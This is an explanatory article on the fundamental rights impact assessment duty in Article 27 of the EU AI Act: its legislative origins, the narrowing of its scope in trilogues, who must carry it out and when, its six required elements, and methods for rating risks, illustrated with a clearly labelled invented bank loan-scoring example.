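# The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act

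## Where the duty came from and why it was disputed

Article 27 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. An organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm those people might suffer and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. It must then report the result to a public authority. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and a regulation of July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027.

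The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital, a municipality or a bank that scores loan applicants with purchased software, uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are high-risk either because they form part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) or because they are used in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit, policing or migration. Article 27 concerns only Annex III systems. The assessment covers the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which include human dignity, non-discrimination, data protection, social assistance and a fair trial.

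Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider has to consider fundamental rights here too, as the Turin law professor Alessandro Mantelero points out in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). But the conformity assessment examines a product with a stated purpose, not what happens when a particular welfare office, with its own staff and claimants, starts using it. The legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac, in an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), attributes a "dual rationale" to the Act, part product safety and part protection of fundamental rights. Of the Act's provisions, the FRIA is the least based on product safety.

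### From company due diligence to Article 29a

The duty grew out of the human rights impact assessment, which companies adopted under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011. A company, or consultants it hires, works out how a project harms or could harm the people around it and what to do about that. Consultants did this in 2014 for the Bisha mine in Eritrea, for example. Mantelero notes that the AI version differs considerably from the earlier practice. Companies mostly commissioned the older assessments after something had already gone wrong, and they could ignore the advice. The assessors studied one industrial site and a wide range of rights, whereas an AI product may have customers all over the world and usually affects only a few rights in each place. The EU made the assessment compulsory and required it before first use.

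Governments had also begun to adapt the idea to algorithms. The Dutch government published its own framework for assessing fundamental rights and algorithms in 2021. In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion for the campaign group Avaaz, Alex Lawrence-Archer (2023) took this as a sign that the Dutch did not think existing data protection assessments were sufficient for this purpose.

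The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The nearest equivalent was Article 29(6), which required "users" (the proposal's term for deployers) to use the provider's information when carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires for risky processing of personal data. Civil society groups wanted more. AlgorithmWatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* called for a mandatory, published assessment that would also cover the environment and the wider public interest. When two European Parliament committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, co-rapporteur Brando Benifei called the assessment "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". His Socialist group and several others favoured it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist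 on importance of impact assessments*.

The European Parliament's negotiating text, adopted on 14 June 2023, included the duty as a new Article 29a. It applied to every deployer of an Annex III system, public or private, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The deployer had to draw up a detailed plan for mitigating the harms it identified. If it could not produce such a plan, it could not use the system and had to inform the provider and the national supervisory authority. The text was milder on participation and publicity. Deployers had to involve representatives of affected groups only "to best extent possible", and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were exempt from this requirement. Only public authorities and "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act, had to publish a summary.

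### What the trilogues cut

Parliament, Council and Commission settled the final text in trilogues, the closed negotiations that ran from June to December 2023. They kept the duty but reduced it. The table compares Parliament's version with Article 27 as adopted in 2024. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the adopted wording.

| | Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | Article 27 as adopted (2024) |
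|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems; same exception |
| Legality and environment | Deployer verifies compliance with fundamental rights law and assesses environmental harm | Neither item appears |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan; without a plan, no use | Measures to take if risks materialise; no express bar on use |
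| Affected groups | Involvement "to best extent possible", six weeks to respond; SMEs exempt | No duty; a recital suggests it where appropriate |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and gatekeepers | No duty in Article 27; public authorities enter a summary when they register their use in the EU database |
| Supervisor | Deployer notifies it during the assessment; SMEs exempt | Deployer sends it the results on a template |

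The change in the first row matters most. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI would have had to carry out an assessment under Article 29a but does not have to under Article 27. Recital 96 justifies the narrower scope by the public nature of services in fields such as education, healthcare and housing. It also gives banks and insurers as examples of other deployers covered.

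The demand for cuts came from the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, listed the assessment "sought by the Parliament" among the disputed points that summer, along with the definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses. Spain, which had just taken over the Council presidency, asked the other governments for their views. A presidency note by the Council of the EU (2023) listed the assessment as one of two topics for political agreement on 18 July, and Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported that the governments might agree "subject to adjustments". In late November, however, a further note by the Council of the EU (2023) still listed the assessment among twelve open topics for the fifth trilogue.

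In November, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, objected to the weakening of Parliament's proposal and asked the negotiators to keep the private sector in scope. None of this shows which governments pressed for which cuts. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The summary in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) presented the FRIA as one of the main new elements and referred only to "deployers of high-risk AI", without mentioning that the duty had been narrowed. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

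### The argument from context

Supporters of the duty argued that an AI system's effects on people depend on where, how and on whom someone uses it. Because a provider that sells to many customers cannot foresee all of those settings, they wanted deployers, who know their own setting, to assess the effects before they start using the system. Parliament wrote this reasoning into a recital of its text, which described deployers as "best placed" to understand the concrete use and the people exposed to it.

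Lawrence-Archer paired harmless and serious uses of the same technology to show that effects vary with context. Software that predicts problem-solving skill might set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for jobs in public administration. A text generator might help with wedding speeches or talk to people in a mental health crisis. These pairs are not enough to support the argument, because the Act already sorts systems by intended use and nobody proposed a FRIA for games or wedding speeches. The argument needs examples of systems whose effects vary within their high-risk use.

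Another of Lawrence-Archer's hypothetical cases is a better example. A border agency uses AI to predict where unseaworthy boats carrying migrants will appear, so it can direct its patrols. The agency chooses how many missed boats it will tolerate. If it sets the tolerance too high, no patrol goes to some stretches of sea, and people drown there. The provider could test the software thoroughly and never find this danger, because it comes from a setting the agency chooses.

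It is harder to say how much providers can foresee. Opponents of the duty pointed to Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life. Parliament had itself amended that article to name fundamental rights. Lawrence-Archer answered that providers would still have an incomplete view of the risks, and that asking them to predict every use of a general-purpose system across the EU would be "completely unrealistic". The complaint about burdens therefore also applies to leaving out the duty, since providers would have to examine any risks that deployers did not.

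Still, some of the campaigners' own examples involve faults that a provider could find. Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* (2023) cites a Croatian tool that estimated people's employability. The tool lowered the estimate for women with a child under three and did not show men the question about children. A provider could have found that fault without knowing anything about a particular job centre. Avaaz also cites skin cancer software that works less well on darker skin, and that harm does depend on who a hospital's patients are. But such software is high-risk as a medical device, and Article 29a applied only to Annex III systems, so even Parliament's version would not have covered it.

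Mantelero describes a division of labour in which providers deal with the risks they can find in the product, and deployers deal with the residual risks that only they have the expertise to address. This fits these cases better than the claim that providers generally cannot see the risks. Under this division, the FRIA supplements the conformity assessment, and neither replaces the other.

Even if deployers know the context best, that alone does not mean they must assess it in advance, since supervisors could act after incidents occur. Opponents argued that the Act's rules on incident reporting and market surveillance made prior assessment unnecessary. Lawrence-Archer replied that such rules take effect only after someone's rights have been harmed, and that redress is rarely easy to obtain. Equinet and ENNHRI added that equality law already covers the users of AI, so a weaker duty on users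 would leave equality bodies with less to use in enforcement. These are good reasons for assessing in advance, but they do not show that a deployer will do so honestly, since it has usually chosen the system already and wants to use it.

The academics who campaigned for the duty in September 2023 seem to have had this weakness in mind. Gianclaudio Malgieri, Vincenzo Tiani and Mantelero launched an appeal through the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, so Mantelero's later scholarship on the FRIA is that of a participant. More than 100 academics had signed by the time of the announcement, which Tafani (2023) circulated in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, and ANSA (2023) reported more than 150 signatories on 27 September. They wanted the duty to bind both public and private institutions, and they set four conditions: clear parameters for the assessment,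 public summaries of the results, participation by affected people, and a role for independent public authorities in the process or in audits. The last three are outside checks on a deployer that would otherwise be assessing itself.

Civil society organisations asked for more than Parliament had. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which thirteen groups drafted, asked that all deployers assess and publish before each deployment. Parliament's text referred only to first use and limited publication to public authorities and gatekeepers. An open letter published by Amnesty International (2023) in September called the mandatory assessment a "central safeguard" against the abuse of AI by public authorities, especially in member states where the rule of law is already shaky. In October, Amnesty International (2023) and others sent a second letter urging Parliament's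 negotiators to resist any dilution.

Avaaz claimed too much when it wrote that a FRIA would have prevented the injustice of the Top 600, a Dutch risk-profiling scheme that wrongly labelled young people as likely criminals and exposed them to repeated arrests and searches. An assessment might have alerted the police to the danger, but they might not have changed course, especially under the adopted text, which drops the express rule against using a system whose risks the deployer cannot mitigate.

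### Cost and competence

The objections to the duty are easier to find in its supporters' replies than in statements by governments or companies, and supporters may not have stated them at their strongest. Besides claiming that the FRIA duplicated the DPIA, opponents mainly argued that assessments cost too much and that deployers could not do them well.

Opponents argued that the paperwork would hold back innovation and bring little benefit. In November 2023, *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog) asked whether the FRIA would be one of deployers' "heaviest responsibilities", since it came on top of the impact assessments they already had to perform. It also reported that the private sector and the Council wanted two years to prepare for the Act, while Parliament wanted one. Parliament had itself partly accepted the concern about burden when it excused SMEs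 from consultation on the ground that they lacked resources.

Avaaz answered that a deployer could build on the provider's assessment and would need to add only the actual context and the people affected. A deployer that found a problem could either ask the provider to fix it or change its own use of the system, for instance by leaving out data likely to cause bias. Avaaz also thought that companies would save on lawsuits and reputational damage. It quoted an investor group, representing €1.55 trillion in assets, which expected steadier returns from such assessments. In Avaaz's poll of 800 people in Spanish SMEs, 85.2% wanted a legal duty for all companies that deploy high-risk AI, and 12.7% saw no benefit in one.

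The poll is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a third of the respondents were using or developing AI at work and Avaaz had a stake in the answer. The argument about liability is also weak. Avaaz maintained that "international jurisprudence" would prevent deployers from passing blame back to their suppliers, but its evidence was a consultants' assessment of Microsoft's dealings with the New York police, under UN principles that no court enforces. The biggest gap in Avaaz's case is that it gave no figure for what an assessment costs. It also conceded that the duty could be limited to the "highest risk" uses, such as medicine, policing and border control. Because Avaaz was a leading supporter, this concession made the dispute partly about which uses to cover. The negotiators applied the duty mainly to public services, which spares most private companies the expense. But the argument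 from context applies to private companies too, because hiring software depends on its setting as much at a private employer as at a ministry.

The objection that deployers may lack the necessary competence has held up better. A deployer may be a small municipality with no lawyer who knows the case law on the Charter. Avaaz accepted that the Commission or a new AI Office would have to help, and 47.8% of the poll respondents who favoured the duty said they would want such guidance. Avaaz also argued that organisations would learn, as they had when data protection law was introduced. Mantelero supports the duty, but he says the FRIA is necessarily the work of experts, which templates can make easier but cannot automate. He also admits that there is little experience of such assessments for AI.

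Later evidence supports the sceptics' factual claims. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI in fields such as asylum, education and employment. In slides on the findings, FRA (2025) reported that existing impact assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights, and that awareness of those risks had grown somewhat since 2020 but remained limited. The agency proposed templates, training and tailored guidance with examples. This is a reasonable response if deployers lack practice, but it helps less if they lack staff with the time and training to use the guidance.

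Deployers also need information about the system that only the provider can give them. The Act therefore requires providers to supply instructions for use that describe the system's limitations and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger fundamental rights. Avaaz expected deployers to ask the seller further questions and to buy a different product if the answers were poor. That can be hard, as Avaaz's own example of SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, shows. SCHUFA treats its scoring method as a trade secret, and Avaaz suggested that a deployer troubled by the secrecy would choose another product. But a bank that did so would lose access to SCHUFA's records on around 70 million people, nearly every adult in the country.

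## Who must carry out an assessment, and when

Article 27(1) defines the scope of the duty in one long sentence that is easy to misread. A deployer can determine whether it must carry out a FRIA by asking five questions in order.

1. Does the system's intended purpose appear in Annex III? A system that is high-risk only under Annex I needs no FRIA.
2. Has the provider validly exempted the system under Article 6(3), which releases Annex III systems that pose no significant risk? If so, no FRIA is due.
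3. Does the provider intend the system for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III)? If so, no FRIA is due.
4. Is the deployer a public body, or a private entity that provides public services? If so, it must carry out a FRIA.
5. If it is neither, does it use the system to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals (point 5(b)), or to assess risks and set prices for their life or health insurance (point 5(c))? If so, it must carry out a FRIA. If not, it has no such duty.

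### Why the answer depends on the provider

A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which will not be binding even when final, apply this to general-purpose systems too. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A municipality that assesses benefit claims with a general chatbot therefore cannot assume that it is exempt from Article 27. If the provider did exclude that use, the municipality changes the intended purpose by using the chatbot this way and takes on the provider's obligations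 as well.

Annex III has eight headings, but it covers only the specific uses listed under them. A deployer is not exempt just because an official signs off every decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, except as evidence that a system performs only the minor tasks covered by Article 6(3).

That article lets a provider exempt a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, gives examples of software that may qualify, such as a tool that translates foreign-language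 applications or one that summarises medical reports for a case handler. Many systems that evaluate claimants or borrowers will profile them and so cannot qualify.

The provider makes this decision, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. A provider that wrongly exempts its product may therefore lead all its customers to skip the FRIA, at least until an authority notices the error.

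### Hard cases

The exemption for critical infrastructure depends on the system's purpose, not the deployer's line of business. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024) explains that the exemption covers safety components in the operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A water company may still have to carry out a FRIA for other AI systems it uses.

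| Deployer and use | Place in the Act | FRIA? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality checking benefit claims | Point 5(a) | Yes | A tool that only translates the claims may be exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Private hospital ranking emergency patients by urgency | Point 5(d) | Yes, as a provider of public services | Diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device needs none |
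| Private firm screening CVs | Point 4(a) | No | A ministry using the same software must assess |
| Bank scoring individual loan applicants | Point 5(b) | Yes | A system that assesses only companies is not high-risk |
| Bank detecting fraud | Exception in point 5(b) | No | The exception fails if fraud detection is not the main intended use |
| Car insurer setting premiums | Not in Annex III | No | Pricing health or life policies falls under point 5(c) |
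| Water utility using AI as a safety component in its supply network | Point 2 | No | Predicting whether individual customers will pay may fall under point 5(b) |

The last row is based on the draft guidelines' broad definition of creditworthiness, which McCann FitzGerald says covers a person's ability and willingness to pay for "services provided or credit granted". Under that definition, a private water or telephone company that predicts which customers won't pay their bills could have to carry out a FRIA, even though it doesn't lend money.

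For banks, the hard part is separating individuals from businesses. The European Commission's draft excludes systems that assess a company's accounts. It also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The draft is less clear on sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, yet one of its examples excludes a system that uses only business data to score the owner of an unincorporated business. A lender whose product mixes household and business finances would be unwise to rely on that example.

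Insurers have no exception for fraud detection. The law firm William Fry points out that a system that prices life or health policies remains high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose. Claims management and product design fall outside point 5(c).

Some compliance guides get the scope wrong. *FRIA Template for Annex III, 4 (Employment AI)* tells employers that anyone deploying employment AI must produce a FRIA before it goes live. A ministry must do so, but most private companies need not. A guide to deployers' obligations by the law firm Taylor Wessing lists fraud detection among the financial uses that require an assessment, although point 5(b) expressly excludes it. The first mistake matters more, because hiring is one of the most common uses in Annex III and an employer that believes the guide would prepare and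 submit a document that is not legally required.

### Private entities providing public services

The Act does not define "private entities providing public services". Recital 96, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, links such entities to "tasks in the public interest" and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private university or a hospital that treats publicly insured patients fits easily. A clinic that performs only cosmetic surgery is harder to classify, because it works in healthcare but its service is hard to call a public task. The clinic is covered if working in a listed field is enough, but probably not if the deployer needs some public mandate or funding. The recital supports both readings, since it refers to tasks in the public interest but then lists whole fields.

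It is also unclear which uses such an entity must assess. Article 27(1) covers deployers that "are" private entities providing public services, and does not limit the duty to the systems they use to provide those services. On a literal reading, a private hospital that uses AI software to screen nurses' CVs must carry out a FRIA, while a factory using the same software need not. The text does not treat hiring differently from providing care, though one could argue that the hospital acts as an ordinary employer when it hires.

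Where Annex III refers to use by public authorities, it also covers use on their behalf. The European Commission explains in its draft that this is meant to prevent circumvention. A company that uses an AI system to decide benefit claims for a city is therefore using a high-risk system, just as the city would be, and would struggle to argue that it provides no public service.

A draft explanatory notice from the European Commission covers which deployers must carry out an assessment and when, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026). The notice and the template it accompanies are open for comment until 15 January 2027 and may change, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

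### First use and later changes

Under Article 27(2), as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the duty applies to the "first use" of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an existing FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. For example, a city that has assessed a benefits tool for one district office can rely on that assessment for another if the claimants and procedures are similar.

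Letting deployers rely on the provider's assessment is harder to reconcile with the argument that deployers know their own setting best. Such reliance makes sense for the parts of an assessment that concern the product, such as how often the software makes mistakes and which groups it serves badly. The words "similar cases" should limit reliance to roughly those parts, but the Act does not say how similar the cases must be.

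After first use, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any element of the assessment has changed or is out of date. Such changes might include a new group of claimants, more frequent use or a different arrangement for human oversight. Article 27 sets no review date, so a deployer that never checks its assessment may never consider it out of date. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer organisation, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. That description fits these rules, since the deployer itself judges both whether a case is similar and whether circumstances have changed.

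### From August 2026 to December 2027

Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It did not change the scope and timing rules in Article 27(1) and (2).

The regulation's recitals give two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and other guidance for high-risk systems were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the rules. The legislators thought that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Late standards justify the delay better for providers, who build their products to them, than for deployers. But Article 27(3) requires deployers to submit a completed template, and the AI Office did not publish even a draft until 16 November 2026, so deployers would have had no template to complete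 on the original date.

### Systems already on the market

The same regulation rewrote Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new rules start, the Act applies to its "operators" only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include deployers among operators. A recital adds that if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

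It is unclear how this affects the FRIA. Suppose that in 2029 a bank starts using a loan-scoring product that its provider has sold unchanged since 2026. The bank's first use would trigger Article 27, but on a literal reading of Article 111(2) the Act does not apply to operators of that product, so the bank would not have to carry out an assessment. McCann FitzGerald describes the exemption as covering systems "in use" before 2 December 2027, which could mean that this bank is not exempt. The recital on later units points towards exempting it.

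The literal reading seems legally stronger, but weaker as policy. According to the recital, the aim is to give providers more time, and under this reading the protection depends on the product's design. But a FRIA concerns the setting in which a system is used, and a bank could use an old scoring system on an entirely new group of borrowers without changing its design.

As a public authority, a city that has used benefits software since 2025 must comply with the Act by August 2030, but Article 27 requires an assessment before first use, which has already happened. The city must probably assess the system by the 2030 deadline, since otherwise the deadline would have no effect under Article 27, but neither the Act nor the new recitals confirm this. It is also unclear whether a city that adopts an old product in 2028 must assess it at once or may wait until 2030. A private school or hospital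 may not count as a public authority, so the 2030 deadline may not apply to its older systems, even though Article 27 treats it like a public body for new ones.

### The private employers left out

Most private employers do not have to carry out a FRIA, however much they rely on AI to hire, promote or dismiss staff. Parliament's text would have included them, and the case for including them is strong. Annex III lists hiring software because it can shut people out of work, and an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses as much at a supermarket chain as at a ministry. The duty also does not depend on how many people the system affects. On the literal reading, a small private school that ranks a few dozen applicants must carry out a FRIA, while a retailer that filters hundreds of thousands need not.

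Exempting most private employers can be defended as proportionate. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small enterprises, for which another written assessment is a real burden. Private employers also have other duties. They must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as Taylor Wessing sets out, and tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them. There is also a principled reason to treat public bodies more strictly, because the Charter is addressed chiefly to public authorities and people claiming benefits cannot apply to a competing welfare office.

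This justifies exempting small firms but not large ones, which a threshold based on staff or number of applicants could have covered. The legislators included private lenders and insurers, so they cannot have thought that only public power calls for an assessment. Recital 96 mentions banks and insurers but doesn't explain why credit should be covered and jobs should not. Informing applicants is also a weaker protection, because an employer can do it without looking for the harm its software might cause.

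The Commission cannot extend the obligation to private employers by adding uses to Annex III, because Annex III already covers employment and the limit is in Article 27 itself. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend that article. But Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a national parliament could require private employers to carry out a similar assessment.

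## Carrying out the assessment

Article 27(1) lists six elements, (a) to (f), that a FRIA must contain. It does not specify how much detail each needs, so a deployer could cover all six quickly without learning anything from the assessment.

### What the six elements require

For element (a), the deployer describes its own process, which must keep to the use the provider intended. To answer sufficiently, a benefits office would explain at what point a claim reaches the software, what the software produces, which official sees the result and what that official may do with it. It would also explain what happens to the claimant next, such as whether payments stop during an investigation. An empty answer would be "the system supports the efficient handling of claims". Many deployers may write something like this. Reichel (2026) reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte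 und Demokratie*, a set of slides from FRA, that efficiency was often the main or even the only purpose people gave for using AI. Stating that purpose doesn't help anyone find the point at which a claimant could come to harm, even though saving time is a good reason to buy software.

Element (b), the period and frequency of use, can greatly change the size of a risk. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants each time it runs. If the office runs it once a year, an honest claimant has a 1% chance of a false flag that year. If the office runs it every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. In practice, the same people may be flagged repeatedly, which is better for most claimants and much worse for a few. The deployer should therefore give the start date, any end date or trial period, the number of decisions, and how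 often the same person is assessed, rather than just writing "continuously".

Element (c) covers the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect "in the specific context". The category "claimants" is too broad if the software may work less well for some of them, such as people with irregular incomes or with names that officials spell in several ways. It also leaves out claimants' children, who are affected when a payment stops.

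The most demanding element is (d), the specific risks of harm to those groups, for which the deployer must take the provider's information into account. A sufficient answer connects a weakness in the system or process with a group, a consequence and a Charter right. FRA gives an example from asylum procedures, where authorities may use software that assesses a person's language to help establish their country of origin. If the software makes a mistake, perhaps because of bias, and staff do not correct it, the person's right to asylum is at risk. A list of Charter rights with "low" beside each one identifies no specific risk. "There is a risk of bias" is hardly better, since it leaves out who would be harmed and how.

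For human oversight, element (e), the deployer should state who takes the final decision, what training that person has, what they see besides the score, and whether they can depart from the score without asking a superior. The usual answer, that a human takes the final decision, gives none of this information. The deployer should also work out how much time the person has for each case. An official who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be too little to find an error, even with full authority to correct it.

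Element (f) covers the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints. The deployer names the person who can suspend the system, states what result would lead them to do so, and explains how earlier decisions would be reopened. A complaints procedure needs a deadline and someone with the power to reverse the decision. It also has to reach people who don't know that software was involved in the decision. A general contact form meets few of these needs.

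Oversight is the only one of the six elements that expressly concerns preventing harm. A deployer that followed the wording closely could describe a serious risk, explain how it would handle complaints, and start using the system. A careful deployer would add preventive measures under (d) or (e).

### The draft template

The European Commission describes the draft template of November 2026 as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides deployers through the assessment. FRA contributed to the template. The accompanying draft notice explains how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's obligations, which should help most with element (d). The Commission plans to offer the template as an automated tool on its AI Act Single Information Platform after adoption.

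The AI Office also wants deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. They had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many did, the office may select cases to balance uses, member states, and types and sizes of deployer. The test should show which questions a small municipality cannot answer. It is less likely to show which questions get empty answers, because a deployer may think "continuously" is enough and find the question easy. To find those, the AI Office would have to compare the completed forms with how the systems work in practice.

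*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is written for public authorities in particular. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the guide is meant to make the FRIA part of how an organisation is run rather than a formality.

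### How organisations assess risks now

FRA's 2025 study gives some idea of how much deployers still have to do. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland and other member states about asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It also held a few focus groups and interviews about education, employment and law enforcement with people whose rights AI systems may affect.

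None of the providers or deployers that FRA interviewed assessed rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias. In some cases, people describing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Still, several interviewees thought the Act would help providers build better AI, so hostility to the rules does not seem to explain the lack of structured assessment.

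These interviews cannot establish what share of European deployers assess rights properly. The interviewees had no template, and the duty did not yet apply to them. According to the FRA (2025) press release, the agency completed the interviews before the Commission proposed the amendments that later postponed the duty. The study therefore describes practice before the duty applied, and it cannot show how well deployers will do once they have guidance. But the agency found the same gap in five quite different fields, so it is hard to attribute to one backward sector.

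### A method for rating risks

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for judging how serious they are. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, may help a little. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. However, such standards add detail to the provider's duty to manage risks under Article 9, and a deployer still has to judge the risks in its own setting.

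Mantelero proposes a method for doing that. The deployer takes one right at a time and rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high:

- **Probability:** how likely the harm is to occur.
- **Exposure:** how much of the affected group it could reach.
- **Gravity:** how badly it would hurt those it reaches.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome or reverse.

The deployer combines probability and exposure to rate the likelihood of the harm, and gravity and effort to rate its severity. Likelihood and severity then determine the level of risk to that right. The deployer decides on measures to reduce the risk, then rates it again to find the residual risk.

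Measuring exposure as a share of the affected group keeps risks to a small minority from being understated because the group is small. Mantelero also rejects averaging across rights, so a low risk to one right cannot offset a high risk to another. Such an average would also have no clear meaning, because the four levels are ranks and nobody knows how much worse "high" is than "medium".

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for researchers applying for EU funding. The note is not official EU guidance, but it includes a case study and a questionnaire. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, notes that the note's annex gives examples of harm under 35 articles of the Charter, which could help a deployer with no human rights lawyer. He adds that it does not mention the 2026 amendments.

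The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers free software that applies a similar scheme. Rijo (2026) explains in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the user describes the system, selects the rights at stake, gives each right four ratings, adds measures and recalculates the residual risk. The program then exports a report. Mantelero led the working group behind the Catalan model, so its resemblance to his method does not independently confirm that method. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Two assessors can rate the same facts differently, and the method can at most make them record where they disagree.

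### An invented example: a bank scores loan applications

Suppose a bank wants to use purchased software to score 40,000 consumer loan applications a year. Before first use, it runs the software on the previous year's applications and asks loan officers to recheck the refusals. The recheck is necessary because refused applicants have no loan to repay, so repayment records cannot show which refusals were wrong. The officers find that the software wrongly refused 360 of 4,000 recent migrants (9%) and 1,440 of 36,000 other applicants (4%). The bank, its figures and its ratings are invented.

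| Element | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The software scores online applications for consumer loans. A score below the cut-off leads to a refusal, which a loan officer reconsiders if the applicant asks. |
| (b) Period and frequency | Two years from March 2028, with about 770 applications a week. Applicants may try again after six months. |
| (c) People affected | Applicants, their co-borrowers and dependants. Recent migrants, who make up 10% of applicants, form a separate group. |
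| (d) Specific risks | Migrants with short domestic credit histories suffer wrongful refusals more than twice as often as others (non-discrimination). Out-of-date income records may distort a score (data protection). |
| (e) Human oversight | Two trained officers check the scores weekly, following the provider's instructions. They can overrule any score and suspend the software. |
| (f) If risks materialise | If the gap between the groups exceeds two percentage points in any quarter, the head of lending suspends the software and officers recheck past refusals. Refusal letters explain how to complain, and an officer new to the case replies within 14 days and can grant the loan. |

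The bank wrongly refuses 1,800 of 40,000 applicants, or 4.5%. This overall rate masks the difference between migrants, at 9%, and other applicants, at 4%. Migrants make up a tenth of applicants but a fifth of those wrongly refused.

For non-discrimination, the bank rates probability as very high because its trial has already shown the harm. It rates exposure as medium because the harm reaches 9% of recent migrants. If the bank had divided the same 360 people by all 40,000 applicants, the figure would have been 0.9% and the rating probably low. Gravity is high because someone without a loan may be unable to buy the car they need for work. Effort is high because applicants cannot tell that their refusal was a mistake. The data protection risk is low on all four factors because few income records are out of date and applicants can correct them with a payslip before the decision.

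The bank then considers having loan officers review every refusal of a recent migrant before the letter goes out, as a remedy. In a second trial, the officers reverse half of the wrongful refusals. That leaves 180 in 4,000, or 4.5%, against 4% for everyone else, and a difference that small could arise by chance in a single year. But the bank now has to record which applicants are recent migrants and let more staff read their files. Someone could misuse or disclose that information, so the bank also has to rate data protection again.

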